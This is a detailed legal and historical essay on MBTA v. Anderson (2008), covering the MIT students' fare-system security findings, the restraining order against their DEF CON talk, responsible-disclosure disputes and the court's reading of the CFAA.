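# MBTA v. Anderson (2008): the court order against a subway-hacking talk and its bearing on AI red-teaming

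## The fare system, the students' findings and the days before the lawsuit

In August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's public transit, sued three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, in the federal court in Boston. The students were due to speak two days later at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, about the security of the city's subway fares. On August 9, the day before the talk, Judge Douglas Woodlock ordered them not to give out information that would materially help anyone attack the fare system, and they cancelled. On August 19 a second judge, George O'Toole, dissolved the order because the computer-crime law behind it probably did not cover speaking to an audience.

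That law was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against breaking into or damaging computers. It is chiefly a criminal law, but it also lets people who suffer damage or loss sue, as the MBTA did. Woodlock's order was a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides. The MBTA then asked for a five-month preliminary injunction, a longer order that a judge can also grant before trial. To get either order, a party must show that it will probably win its case, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later remedy can repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would cause the other side, and that the order fits the public interest.

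A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing the speaker afterwards, and American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders. Both sides also constantly used the phrase "responsible disclosure", which appears in no statute. It refers to the custom among security researchers of telling the owner of a flawed system first and limiting what they publish. The parties never agreed on what this custom required, which explains much of their quarrel over who behaved badly. Under the version in the MBTA's *Complaint* (2008), researchers withhold their findings until the owner's suppliers have fixed the flaw. Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa (2008), in *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's "Motion to Modify Terms"*, argued that researchers need only take reasonable steps not to teach others the attack, and may publish the rest at once.

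### The CharlieTicket

The MBTA had recently replaced its tokens with an automated fare system that cost more than $180 million. Riders could pay with a CharlieTicket, a paper ticket with a magnetic stripe, or a CharlieCard, a plastic card with a chip inside. By the MBTA's figures, the system took in about $700,000 on an average weekday, about $475,000 of it from CharlieCards. The CharlieTicket, which was the part the students actually broke, therefore brought in at most a third of the money.

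*MIT students' report makes security recommendations to T*, a Boston Globe article (Baxter and Bray, 2008), listed four weaknesses in the ticket that the students had described to the MBTA. The value was stored on the ticket, with no matching balance in a central database. Anyone with cheap equipment could read and rewrite the stripe. The data had no cryptographic signature to prevent forgery, and the MBTA had no central system for verifying tickets.

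Each of these weaknesses made the others worse. The stripe on a bank card mostly identifies an account, and the bank keeps the balance, so rewriting the stripe adds no money. A CharlieTicket stored the balance on the stripe itself, and a fare gate that read $20 there had no other record to check it against, so it opened. A signature, which is a number computed with a secret key, would have helped even without a central database, because nobody without the key could produce a valid one for altered data. It would not have stopped exact copies of a genuine ticket, which only some central record of use could catch.

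The students' talk would have shown how to reprogram a ticket to hold up to $655.36, according to *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. That is 65,536 cents, or 2 to the 16th power, which suggests that the ticket stored its value in cents as a 16-bit number. Such a number can only go up to 65,535, or $655.35, so the published figure is probably the number of possible values, not the largest one. If the ticket did store its value this way, the 16-bit maximum was the only limit on the amount a forger could write to it.

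The ticket had one safeguard, a checksum, which is a short number computed from the other data on the stripe. A reader repeats the computation and rejects the ticket if the results differ. This catches damaged stripes and crude tampering, such as changing the balance without updating the checksum. But an ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so it protects the ticket only while outsiders don't know the rule for computing it, and the students had worked out enough to get past it.

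Anderson (2008), in *Declaration of Zack Anderson in Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration*, swore that the students had always planned to leave the checksum out of the talk because it could give an attacker too much help. The slides partly support this. A security professional quoted in the Anderson and colleagues brief found that they showed a field labelled "checksum", and showed it changing with the ticket's value, but did not describe how to compute it. That method was the main part of what the lawyers came to call the "key information", the unpublished details that someone would need to repeat the attack.

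The MBTA could detect some forged tickets. Henderson (2008), the manager in charge of the fare system, described in *Supplemental Declaration of Scott Henderson* linking a ticket pictured in the slides to the serial numbers of several others, whose users he said had ridden without proper payment. Anderson denied that the students ever rode free and said that the testing had not required it. O'Toole did not resolve the question. The Tech observed that, if Henderson was right, the system could detect fraud afterwards but not prevent it.

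The students' report recommended an audit system to detect forged tickets, a central record of each card's value and better physical security in stations. Anderson (2008) added in *MBTA Cryptography Security Analysis*, a page on his website, that the group had developed low-cost, software-only fixes. Henderson estimated that adequate protection would take about five months.

### The CharlieCard

The CharlieCard used the MIFARE Classic, a chip from the Dutch company NXP Semiconductors that many transit systems worldwide had adopted. The chip encrypted its data with a secret algorithm called Crypto-1. Outside researchers had already uncovered much of how this encryption worked. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented a partial reconstruction of the algorithm at a hacker congress in Germany. In March 2008, a group at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands recovered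 a key from a card without expensive equipment.

NXP went to court to stop the Radboud group from publishing its analysis. On July 18, 2008, a court in Arnhem refused, ruling that freedom of expression covers a scientific article and that a democratic society has a great interest in seeing research results published. The MBTA sued in Boston three weeks later. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that the Boston Globe and the Boston Herald had both run articles about the chip's weakness on March 6, so the MBTA could not have learned of it from the students.

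The students had added much less to this work than they advertised. In their conference announcement, they promised "several attacks to completely break the CharlieCard". In their confidential report, as Baxter and Bray summarized it, they said that encryption gave the card some protection but that an attacker could duplicate it. In their brief of August 12, they still maintained that their research had confirmed that an attacker could modify both the ticket and the card. Six days later, Anderson, under oath, called the attack on the card "aspirational".

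At the August 19 hearing, transcribed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Motion Hearing* (2008), the MBTA's lawyer, Ieuan Mahony, accepted that the students had not compromised the CharlieCard. He relied on a longer security analysis they had since supplied, but said the MBTA still worried about what they had not handed over. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil-liberties group that represented the students, said they had only "theoretical information" about possible weaknesses in the card. The card's chip was weak, but the students had not broken the MBTA's use of it. Their boast probably still did them real harm, because it appeared to threaten the card that brought in two thirds of the fares.

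### From the class paper to the August 4 meeting

The work began in spring 2008 as a final project for MIT's course in computer and network security, taught by Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system. A fourth student, Samuel McVeety, worked on the project but not on the talk, and the MBTA did not sue him. The paper received an A. According to Anderson, the teaching assistants offered to post it on the class website, but the students declined because they wanted to discuss their findings with the MBTA first.

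They did not approach the MBTA at that point. On May 15 they proposed a talk to DEF CON. In the proposal, which the MBTA's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion to Convert Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) quotes at length, they promised "several" demonstrations and the release of software for a number of the attacks. One item read "Forging a card (AKA how to get a lot of free money)". Anderson also agreed to supply finished slides and copies of the tools by June 30 for the conference CD if DEF CON chose the talk. On June 30 he told the organizers that the slides were ready to download from a web address, which the MBTA noted apparently needed no password.

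The public announcement opened with the question "Want free subway rides for life?" Anderson later said the students had sensationalized the abstract to make the talk sound fun and draw an audience. That is a plausible explanation from a 21-year-old writing for DEF CON, but the MBTA could easily have read the question as an offer to teach fare evasion.

On July 25 the students emailed Rivest to ask for help arranging a meeting with the MBTA. He was away at a conference, and they wrote again on July 30. That day one of the MBTA's suppliers saw the announcement of the talk and alerted the agency. Rivest called the MBTA on July 31, then told the students that the agency was worried about the talk and had contacted the FBI. Each side could claim to have acted first, because the students had sought a meeting before the MBTA knew of the talk, but the MBTA learned of it before anyone from MIT called.

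Anderson wrote to DEF CON on July 31 to ask whether the students could still change a few slides. The organizers replied that the CDs were already burned and offered to let the students cancel. He answered that they would be all right because they had left out "a couple of key details."

The meeting took place at MIT on August 4 (the complaint misdates it to August 5). The MBTA sent Richard Sullivan, a detective sergeant in its transit police, who brought an FBI agent the students had not expected. The best evidence of what happened is Sullivan's *Supplemental Declaration of Richard Sullivan* (2008), which carries particular weight where it helps the students because he was the MBTA's witness. The students told him several times that they had not hacked into the MBTA's computers or tried to defraud it with counterfeit cards. They said they would withhold the details others would need to exploit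 the flaws, and they promised not to teach anyone how to do so. He asked them for a written summary of every weakness and how to fix it, which they agreed to deliver within two weeks. He wrote that he "did not request any other documents". He also told them that, based on what they had said, they would not face criminal prosecution.

The students left believing the matter was settled. The next day they had DEF CON tone down the announcement. They removed the line about free rides and changed "social engineering attacks we executed on employees" to a survey of "human factors". But in the new text they still promised to break the CharlieCard completely and to release software tools, and the MBTA found it no more reassuring than the old one.

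### What the MBTA asked for, and when

Sullivan told MBTA managers on August 6 that he was confident the students had broken no criminal law and would keep their word, but the managers wanted to check for themselves. Kelley (2008), a deputy general manager, says under oath in *Supplemental Declaration of Joseph Kelley* that he telephoned Rivest that day and asked for the presentation materials and for contact with the students. Rivest called back and said they would email the materials and be available for a conference call on Thursday, August 7. Neither the email nor the call came that day, and Kelley tried Rivest again at about eleven on Friday morning.

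On Friday afternoon the students' confidential report reached the MBTA, ten days ahead of Sullivan's deadline. Henderson read it, called Anderson to tell him that it was interesting but incomplete, and asked for the slides. Anderson said that would be no problem. Meanwhile the MBTA was preparing to sue. Its general counsel, William Mitchell, told an MIT lawyer about the planned restraining order at about five o'clock, according to his declaration (Mitchell, 2008, *Declaration of William A. Mitchell, Jr*). At 6:25 Anderson left Henderson a voicemail saying that the slides were on their way. At 6:49 he left another, apologizing and explaining that his lawyers had told him to wait until they had seen the MBTA's claims. The slides arrived at 4:38 on Saturday morning, a few hours before the hearing.

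The MBTA argued that the students had strung it along. It said that Rivest had acted as their agent, so a request to him counted as a request to them, and pointed out that they had refused to give it slides that people at the conference already had. MIT's lawyer answered that Rivest was nobody's agent. The students had taken one class with him, and he had passed on messages as a courtesy. Anderson swore that the MBTA first asked for the slides on Friday, after he had heard that a lawsuit was coming. Cohn thought it reasonable for people in that position to read the complaint before cooperating further.

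The statements are easier to reconcile than the lawyers suggested. Kelley almost certainly asked for the slides on Wednesday, and part of his message reached the students. Cohn told the court that they hurried their report after Rivest said the MBTA wanted it sooner, but that nobody had told them about the request for slides. It is unclear whether Rivest left that out or the students missed it, and The Tech could not reach Rivest for comment. In an earlier public statement quoted by EFF (2008), the MBTA said the students had agreed at the meeting to provide a copy of the presentation, but Sullivan's declaration contradicts this. The complaint, filed the day the students' report on the flaws arrived, alleged that they had declined to give the MBTA information about the flaws.

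The students can still be criticized for not coming forward much earlier. They first emailed Rivest ten weeks after submitting the DEF CON proposal, and the MBTA had only ten days between his call and the talk. The Boston Globe's editorial *Hacking and free speech* (2008) said they could have spared themselves some trouble by notifying the MBTA right away. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, told The Tech that researchers traditionally give at least a month's notice of a software flaw and longer for hardware, and that he would have tried to allow more time.

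The criticism is fair, but even if the students had written to the MBTA on the day they submitted their proposal, it would have had only 87 days before the talk, and it said it needed five months. Its version of responsible disclosure would have ruled out any talk about the CharlieTicket that August, while the students' version allowed one on any date as long as they withheld the key information.

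Zimmermann also thought that the MBTA should have been "thinking a lot about engineering right now and not litigation". Dan Kaminsky, who had recently found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, also criticized both sides. He told the paper that the students could have handled the disclosure more gracefully, and that the MBTA had responded inappropriately by suing them instead of just asking for time. He called it a "first-contact scenario", since software companies were used to strangers testing their products for free but a transit agency might never have dealt with one.

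## The restraining order of August 9 and the reasons for it

The MBTA's case was assigned to Judge O'Toole, but he was away, so Judge Woodlock, the court's emergency judge, heard the request for a restraining order. He opened the hearing at eleven on Saturday morning, with Ieuan Mahony and several MBTA managers in the courtroom. Jennifer Granick, EFF's civil liberties director, spoke for the students by telephone from San Francisco, and her colleagues and the students joined the call from Las Vegas.

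The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008) is the fullest record of Woodlock's reasoning. Nobody had much time to prepare for the hearing. Mahony had received the slides at 4:38 that morning and had no sworn statement from an expert about them. Granick had a sworn statement from Eric Johanson, a security professional who had reviewed the slides.

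### The argument over the slides

Woodlock first asked whether the talk would contain anything of substance beyond the slides. Granick said no. Mahony then pointed to a slide that announced a demonstration, and to a web address on the first slide where the students offered code. Granick explained that the demonstration would show a forged ticket, which would prove that the students had worked out the checksum but not reveal how. The code consisted of general tools for reading magnetic cards and picking up radio signals from contactless ones, and could not defeat the checksum by itself. Woodlock concluded that the students were offering their audience more than the slides.

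Mahony also objected to the slides themselves. On one, the students had labelled what each part of the raw data from a CharlieTicket's stripe meant. He argued that even without the checksum method, these labels would save an attacker the time needed to decode the data.

Johanson had written that the slides contained no new technique for breaking the CharlieCard's encryption. Woodlock asked why the students then needed to give the talk. Granick answered that they had applied known techniques to a new case and found the CharlieTicket's extra protection inadequate. Woodlock replied that the talk did add something, then, and that it would show hackers where to direct their efforts. When Granick returned to the newspaper stories about the CharlieCard, he summed up her position as "nothing new except what's new and what's new isn't new".

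Granick got into this difficulty partly because she was defending statements about two different products, and only the weakness of the CharlieCard's chip was already well known. About the CharlieTicket, she could reasonably answer that the audience would learn that forgery was possible but not how to do it. Woodlock was right that this knowledge has some value to an attacker, who no longer risks spending weeks on a dead end. But if most of the material was already public, the students could hardly cause the MBTA much new loss by repeating it. Woodlock considered only the other implication, that they would lose little by keeping quiet.

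### Woodlock's reading of the CFAA

The federal court had jurisdiction only because of the CFAA claim, so Woodlock took the lawyers through the statute piece by piece. The argument centered on a provision that penalizes anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, and the MBTA said its system qualified because CharlieTickets worked on trains from Providence, Rhode Island.

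Granick said she could not tell from the complaint what transmission the MBTA was alleging. Woodlock replied, "It's the talk, right now it's the talk tomorrow." She argued that "transmission" meant sending something to a computer, not telling people about one. He thought "information" was broad enough to cover a talk, and noted that the students were also inviting people to download code from their website. He also read "damage" broadly, holding that it would include compromising the MBTA's ability to collect fares. The statute defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

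This reasoning had a gap, because the talk would not damage any computer unless somebody in the audience later used what they had heard. Woodlock's answer was that the students would then be "aiders and abettors". Granick replied that this only showed the MBTA had no claim against the students themselves, who had not compromised its system. Woodlock had earlier reminded Mahony, while questioning the MBTA's claims of loss, of the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, even in a civil suit under that statute. He did not apply the rule to "transmission", where it would have helped the students most.

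The MBTA also had to show at least one of several kinds of harm listed in the statute, such as a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Woodlock saw no evidence of any loss so far. Mahony conceded that he could not recall a specific allegation of $5,000 in the MBTA's papers, but said it was implicit in the number of trips that people paid for with the tickets and cards. Granick argued that a loss must already have happened. Woodlock asked whether any case about injunctions required a court to wait for the loss before acting. She knew of none, and he accepted probable future loss as sufficient.

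He had a point, since courts grant injunctions to prevent harm, and an order issued after the harm would be of little use. But loss was also one of the elements of the violation the MBTA was suing over. He was predicting that the MBTA would win on a claim that was not yet complete and might never be if nobody in the audience forged a ticket.

Woodlock was more skeptical of the MBTA's claim of a threat to public health or safety. Mahony argued that losing revenue might destabilize the transit system and that riders would lose confidence in fare collection. "That's not enough," Woodlock said.

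The MBTA had more success with a provision on damage to government computers used for justice, national defense or national security. Its fare machines shared a network with its antiterrorism cameras, and its project director, Jack McLaughlin, said the video had helped law enforcement agencies with investigations. Woodlock accepted the connection. This was generous to the MBTA, because rewriting the stripe on a paper ticket does not affect the cameras. The agency had some reason to worry about its network, since the slides included photographs of network switches and mentioned Wireshark, a program for capturing network traffic. But it had not shown that the students had captured any traffic.

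### The advertisement and the custom of warning the owner

The line "Want free subway rides for life?" seems to have influenced Woodlock more than any technical detail. He brought it up when Granick argued about the statute, when she turned to the First Amendment, and again when she objected to the wording of his order. The students had dropped the line from their announcement on August 5, but one of the slides still promised free subway rides for life. Woodlock took this as an offer to help people steal from the MBTA. Granick maintained that the students' purpose was research and education, and that the First Amendment protects even instructions unless the speaker intends the listener to use them to commit an offense.

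Woodlock also relied on what he understood to be the computer industry's standards for disclosing flaws. The MBTA's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* quoted Microsoft and Google to support the agency's strict version of responsible disclosure. Woodlock found that the students had not given the MBTA all the information it needed to protect itself. He used the industry's standards in weighing the harms, though he did not treat them as law. He thought students who were ignoring their own field's best practices would suffer little if a court made them wait.

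His evidence on this point was one-sided. Microsoft and Google receive such reports and have an interest in researchers keeping quiet until a fix is ready. Eleven computer scientists described the custom differently in a letter, but it did not reach the court until August 12. Woodlock also did not know that Detective Sullivan had asked the students only for a written summary. Kessel (2008) pointed out for the students, in *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order*, that the MBTA filed Sullivan's statement to that effect on August 15. Granick did tell Woodlock that the August 4 meeting had ended with an agreement on a short report, but she had no sworn statement from the students to support this.

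Woodlock wondered aloud whether the students had had "adequate adult supervision" and suggested someone should advise them not to become a test case. MIT's lawyer, Jeffrey Swope, objected that the judge had heard no evidence about the university's supervision. In his ruling, Woodlock acknowledged that distributing research has value and that the case had "First Amendment dimensions", but he said the balance depended on people's willingness to accept some restraint. He did not discuss the strong presumption against prior restraints.

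### What the order barred and what it left open

The MBTA had asked for much more than it got. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), an entry in a database of legal threats to online speech, it wanted to stop the students from saying publicly that anyone had compromised the system's security, circulating the conference announcement, or suggesting that MIT approved of their work. It also wanted to make them hand over enough information to replicate and repair the flaws. Woodlock granted none of these requests.

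The written order, Woodlock's *Temporary Restraining Order* (2008), barred the students from sharing programs, code, commands or information if these would "assist another in any material way" in getting around the fare system's security or attacking it by other means. The order also applied to anyone acting in concert with them. It took effect at 1:30 that afternoon and was to last ten days.

The students could therefore still go on stage. Woodlock said he would not forbid them to take part in discussions at DEF CON, or to say that the fare system was insecure, which he called "open to fair comment". He refused to count the MBTA's embarrassment as a harm. But he declined to "red pencil" the presentation, so the students would have to decide for themselves which slides were safe. He warned that if they guessed wrong, they risked contempt proceedings, criminal prosecution and a claim for the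 MBTA's lost revenue.

Granick objected that the order was too vague to follow. Woodlock had said he was worried that "smart people" would find a way to impose losses on the MBTA, but the students could not know in advance what smart people might find useful, so it might be sensible for them to cancel the whole talk, including the parts he meant to allow. Woodlock replied that he had taken the language from the statute, and that three people who had advertised free subway rides for life could presumably apply it.

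That was only partly true. The list of programs, information, code and commands did come from the CFAA, but the words Granick objected to, "assist another in any material way", came from the proposed order in the MBTA's *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. Woodlock's remarks had made those words harder to apply. Earlier in the hearing he had suggested that the students might help hackers merely by drawing their attention to the checksum, yet he was now allowing the students to say that the system was insecure. It was unclear whether they could show the labelled stripe data, or hold up a forged ticket without explaining how they had made it.

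The students cancelled the talk on EFF's advice. They later told the court that their lawyers had felt compelled to give it because neither Woodlock nor the MBTA could offer clear guidance. Given the risk of contempt, a careful lawyer probably could not have recommended anything else.

The MBTA disagreed in its *Plaintiff's Opposition to Cross Motion for Reconsideration* (2008), filed on August 14. It argued that the order did not stop the students from doing anything they had planned, since they had always said they would withhold the key information. It added that nobody could "materially assist" an attacker with facts that were already public. The conference was over by then, so this reading of the order came too late to guide the students. Kessel replied that the MBTA was wrong about the law, because if the students never meant to reveal the key information, it had no grounds for an injunction.

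### The report on the public docket

The MBTA's own timeline showed that conference attendees had received the slides on Thursday, August 7, two days before Woodlock ruled. It also showed that the students' confidential report became public at two o'clock on Saturday, half an hour after the order took effect. The MBTA had attached the report, unsealed, as an exhibit to Henderson's declaration, so anyone could get it from the court's electronic docket.

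EFF heard about this from people at DEF CON. Shortly after five, Granick telephoned Mahony and then emailed him to say that the report contained the checksum information an attacker needed to forge a ticket, and urged him to have it removed. Mahony (2008) answered on Sunday that the MBTA and one of its suppliers had reviewed the report again and did not think it was as risky as she did. He conceded that the report and slides together revealed more than the report alone, but said the MBTA might have avoided this if the students had sent the slides sooner. He said it would not seek emergency measures. Granick replied that her clients appeared to be more cautious about disclosing vulnerability information than his were.

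The Tech reported that someone with the slides and the report could duplicate the attack on the CharlieTicket, and both documents soon circulated widely online. Dan Kaminsky told The Tech that trying to suppress a talk "just highlights the speech you're trying to suppress".

The talk would have revealed less than the two documents together, so the MBTA could not call it dangerous without conceding that the documents were dangerous too, and that it had itself published the more dangerous one. Its August 14 brief rated the sensitivity of both as "None/Low", although Mahony had told Woodlock five days earlier that the slides would save attackers time. The MBTA now said that its real concern was material it had not seen. It reasoned that Rivest would probably not have given an A for the work in the slides and the report, so there must be more. This was a fair guess, since the students had not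 handed over their class paper.

### The August 11 motion and the August 14 hearing

Granick asked the MBTA early on Monday, August 11, to agree to lift the order, because the conference was over and the information was public. Mahony refused and proposed mediation. Later that day the MBTA filed a motion to insert "non-public" before "information", which would have let the students discuss facts that anyone could already find.

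The students opposed the change the next day and asked the court to reconsider the whole order. They argued that the new wording would still leave them guessing about what counted as material help and would still prevent them from publishing facts they had found lawfully. They also complained that they could not defend their work. The MBTA's motion had suggested that the whole thing might be a "prank", and its general manager, Daniel Grabauskas, had told the Boston Globe he was confident that the agency could dismiss or deal with these claims as it had with earlier ones. Under the order, the students could safely reply that the system was insecure, but they could not safely offer much proof.

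O'Toole took over the case at a hearing on August 14. Hanna (2008) reported in *Court tells students to disclose hacker secrets in T case* that he declined to lift the order, saying he needed more information to reach "a sounder decision about the facts of the case". He did not rule that Woodlock had been right. He postponed both the students' request and the MBTA's until August 19, when the order was due to expire, so he did not add "non-public" to the order either.

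In the meantime, O'Toole granted part of the MBTA's motion to make the defendants answer its requests for evidence. The MBTA had made seven requests for documents and wanted to question Anderson for four hours and Rivest for two, all on the following day. O'Toole ordered the students to produce their class paper and their correspondence with the DEF CON organizers. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he also ordered them to produce any software and other materials they had planned to distribute at the conference. He first gave them until 4 p.m. the next day, then extended the deadline to 7 p.m. on Saturday, August 16.

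Granick protested that the students had already given the court "the entire universe of information" in a sealed 30-page document that included details they had never meant to publish. The students handed over the correspondence but asked O'Toole to reconsider the rest of his order. EFF's *Defendants' Motion for Reconsideration and/or Modification of August 14, 2008 Discovery Order* (2008) argued that he had not applied the test that federal courts in the region use to protect unpublished academic research. It added that the MBTA was using the lawsuit to get research that Woodlock had already refused to make the students hand over.

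## The defense, the ruling of August 19 and the end of the case

Late on August 18, the day before the next hearing, the MBTA asked Judge O'Toole to replace the restraining order with a preliminary injunction. Its *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2008) kept the disputed phrase about assisting others "in any material way" but limited the ban to non-public material. The injunction would have run until January 1, 2009, because the MBTA said it needed about five months to fix the CharlieTicket.

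The students themselves had supplied the best evidence for this request. On August 13 they gave the MBTA the 30-page security analysis that they also filed under seal with the court. The MBTA and its suppliers concluded from it that the students could clone and counterfeit CharlieTickets. Mahony called the analysis "wonderful", though the MBTA had suggested only days earlier that the whole thing might be a prank. He argued that the danger it revealed justified keeping the students quiet until the MBTA had made its repairs.

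Cohn sorted the students' information into three groups: what was already public, the key information that the students said they would never publish, and background they wanted to publish, which would explain and support their findings without letting anyone copy the attack. In its memorandum of August 18, the MBTA distinguished only between public and non-public material, and called everything non-public about the fare system "key information". This let it repeat its argument that an injunction would stop nothing the students had planned to say, although they had promised to withhold only part of the non-public material. In practice, the injunction would have stopped them from publishing the background.

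The MBTA also accused the students of breaking the law during their research. One slide seemed to show how to turn a $1.25 ticket into a $100 one, and Henderson had linked the ticket on it to unpaid travel. The memorandum called the travel a clear violation of the CFAA. Anderson had denied any free riding, and Cohn complained that the MBTA had not explained who had done what, or where. Mahony offered to show the evidence only to the students' lawyers, after he had questioned the students, because details of the fraud detection would help hackers.

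That was a reasonable precaution, but it left O'Toole with an accusation he could not test. Cohn also pointed out that the injunction did not match the alleged offense, because it would stop the students from speaking but would not stop anyone from riding free. A few unpaid fares might at most support a case in small claims court.

### The meaning of "transmission"

Cohn's main argument was that the MBTA had no claim under the CFAA. Woodlock had read the statute's ban on harmful transmissions of "information" as covering a conference talk, but the students' lawyers said that Congress meant sending something to a computer. Their first argument for this relied on a comma in the provision, which punishes someone who knowingly causes a transmission and as a result "intentionally causes damage without authorization, to a protected computer". They argued that the comma ties "to a protected computer"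 to the transmission as well as to the damage, so a violator must send something to a protected computer and damage that same computer. The comma alone is weak support for this reading, since the drafters may only have meant to set off "without authorization".

The students had a stronger argument from another part of the statute. Section 1030(a)(1) punishes people who obtain classified information by breaking into a computer and then pass it on. Congress wrote "communicates, delivers, transmits" in that section and added "to any person not entitled to receive it". The word "transmits" does not help the students much, because it plainly includes giving information to people there. But Congress named a human recipient when it meant one, and it named none in the provision the MBTA was using.

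The history of the provision supported the same reading. Until 1994 the CFAA dealt mainly with unauthorized access. A virus writer could damage distant computers without gaining access to them in the usual sense, so Congress added a ban on destructive transmissions that year and reworded it in 1996. The students' lawyers quoted Senator Patrick Leahy on destructive programs that damage remote computers and Representative Bob Goodlatte on people who use a computer to send a virus.

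The lawyers also cited a concession by the federal government in *United States v. McDanel*. A trial court had convicted Bret McDanel under the CFAA after he emailed a company's customers about a security flaw in its service. On appeal, the prosecutors asked the court to reverse the conviction. The students' brief presented this as confirmation that "transmission" does not include speech to people. The concession deserved some weight because prosecutors rarely have a reason to narrow a statute they enforce. But the government's position in one appeal did not bind O'Toole, and he did not mention it.

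The MBTA relied on a dictionary that defined "transmit" as sending something from one person or place to another, or communicating news. Cohn answered that the same entry included the technical meaning she preferred. Kessel cited a 2006 appeals court opinion by Judge Richard Posner, who doubted that pressing a delete key should count as a "transmission" even though it sends a command to the computer. Kessel wrote that under the MBTA's reading, merely telling someone about the delete key would count as one.

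The MBTA's better argument concerned harm done through a chain of people. A virus attached to an email may do nothing until an unsuspecting recipient opens it. The MBTA said that if the statute required the same person to send the information and do the damage, the virus writer would escape liability. Kessel replied that in this example somebody still sends harmful code to a computer, and only the damage comes later. The example also differs from the talk because the email's recipient does not know what the attachment will do, whereas an audience member who forged a ticket would be choosing to commit a crime.

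Mahony warned that a narrow reading would also protect terrorists who met to share ways of attacking banks or the courts. He thought judges should read the statute broadly and rely on the First Amendment's exception for incitement to identify dangerous speech. But that exception only removes a constitutional defense, so the MBTA still had to name a law that the talk would violate. Kessel argued that the MBTA could not rely on Woodlock's theory of aiding and abetting, because the CFAA allows civil suits only over actual violations.

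### Banning speech and punishing it afterwards

The students' lawyers argued that even if the CFAA did cover the talk, the First Amendment would not allow a court to ban it in advance. Their main precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg had taken the documents unlawfully, and the government said that publication would endanger national security. Cohn argued that if those circumstances could not justify a prior restraint, neither could a claim that the students had broken some law and might inspire fare evasion.

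The comparison has a weakness, since nobody could use a history of the war as instructions. The students' brief mentioned a closer case from 1979, in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing technical information about the hydrogen bomb. That judge thought publication gravely threatened national security, whereas the MBTA stood to lose fares.

The MBTA cited two cases in response, both about speech the First Amendment does not protect. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The MBTA pointed to slides that read "And this is very illegal!" and "You now have free subway rides for life", and to the "black hats", or malicious hackers, in the DEF CON audience. The slides were foolish, but they did not meet the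 test. The audience would have been in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 miles from Boston's fare gates, and without the checksum method they would have had to work out the hardest step themselves.

*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) supported the MBTA's position better because it dealt with instructions. An appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. The students, by contrast, had told the transit police they would not teach anyone to exploit the flaws, and the MBTA's detective had believed them.

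Both cases also concerned punishment or damages after the speech. Cohn said this was true of every case the MBTA had cited on incitement and on aiding and abetting. A court that acts afterwards knows what the speaker said and what harm followed, but O'Toole would have had to predict both, for a talk that the students no longer planned to give. Mahony stressed that the ban would last only five months, but the students' brief quoted a Supreme Court opinion under which losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury.

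Eleven computer scientists supported the students in a letter to O'Toole, *Letter from Computer Science Professors and Computer Scientists* (2008). They agreed with the students about responsible disclosure and wrote that vendors should not have complete control over publication. They also warned that orders like Woodlock's could have a "dangerous impact" on security research, as Heussner (2008) reported in *Leading Computer Scientists Defend Student Hackers*. One of them, Steven Bellovin of Columbia University, called the order "blatantly unconstitutional" in *The MBTA versus (Student) Security Researchers* (2008), published on his website. He also called it bad public policy, because people need such research to build better systems.

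Mahony said he agreed with much of the letter, including its support for "sensible publication", but objected that the scientists had not considered researchers who break the law to find a flaw. He said that network owners were as afraid of irresponsible researchers as researchers were of lawsuits, and that a carefully limited order would give both sides clear rules. He too criticized the students for coming forward so late, but he had already conceded that no law required responsible disclosure.

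In *National security and free speech*, a Boston Globe opinion article, the civil-liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate (2008) instead blamed the order on judges' excessive deference to security claims since the attacks of September 11, 2001. He noted that the MBTA had invoked its role in homeland security and cited a $4 million federal grant for emergency communications. His explanation probably overstates the influence of national security. Woodlock did accept the MBTA's argument about its antiterrorism cameras, but he showed far more concern about the advertisement and the fares.

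Silverglate also quoted the CFAA as covering transmissions "to a computer or computer system". Those words would have settled the dispute in the students' favor, but they came from the 1994 version, which Congress had replaced. The MBTA could have argued that Congress dropped them in 1996 to widen the law, but its August 18 memorandum did not.

### O'Toole's ruling

O'Toole ruled from the bench as soon as the lawyers had finished. He said that many people were interested in the broad issues but that his interest was "rather limited", according to the transcript published by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. His jurisdiction depended on the MBTA's claim under a single federal statute.

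The judge began with the MBTA's chances of winning, which he treated as the most important factor. He was willing to assume that the students had undisclosed information that might help people clone or forge CharlieTickets, because the MBTA would probably lose even then. He therefore didn't need to settle the dispute over what they had withheld. He agreed with the students that giving information to an audience was probably not a "transmission" under the CFAA. He called their reading of the comma "completely orthodox", and added that "information" appears in a list with the technical terms "program", "code" and "command". He found only modest help in the legislative history, but thought it suggested that Congress was mainly concerned with viruses and worms.

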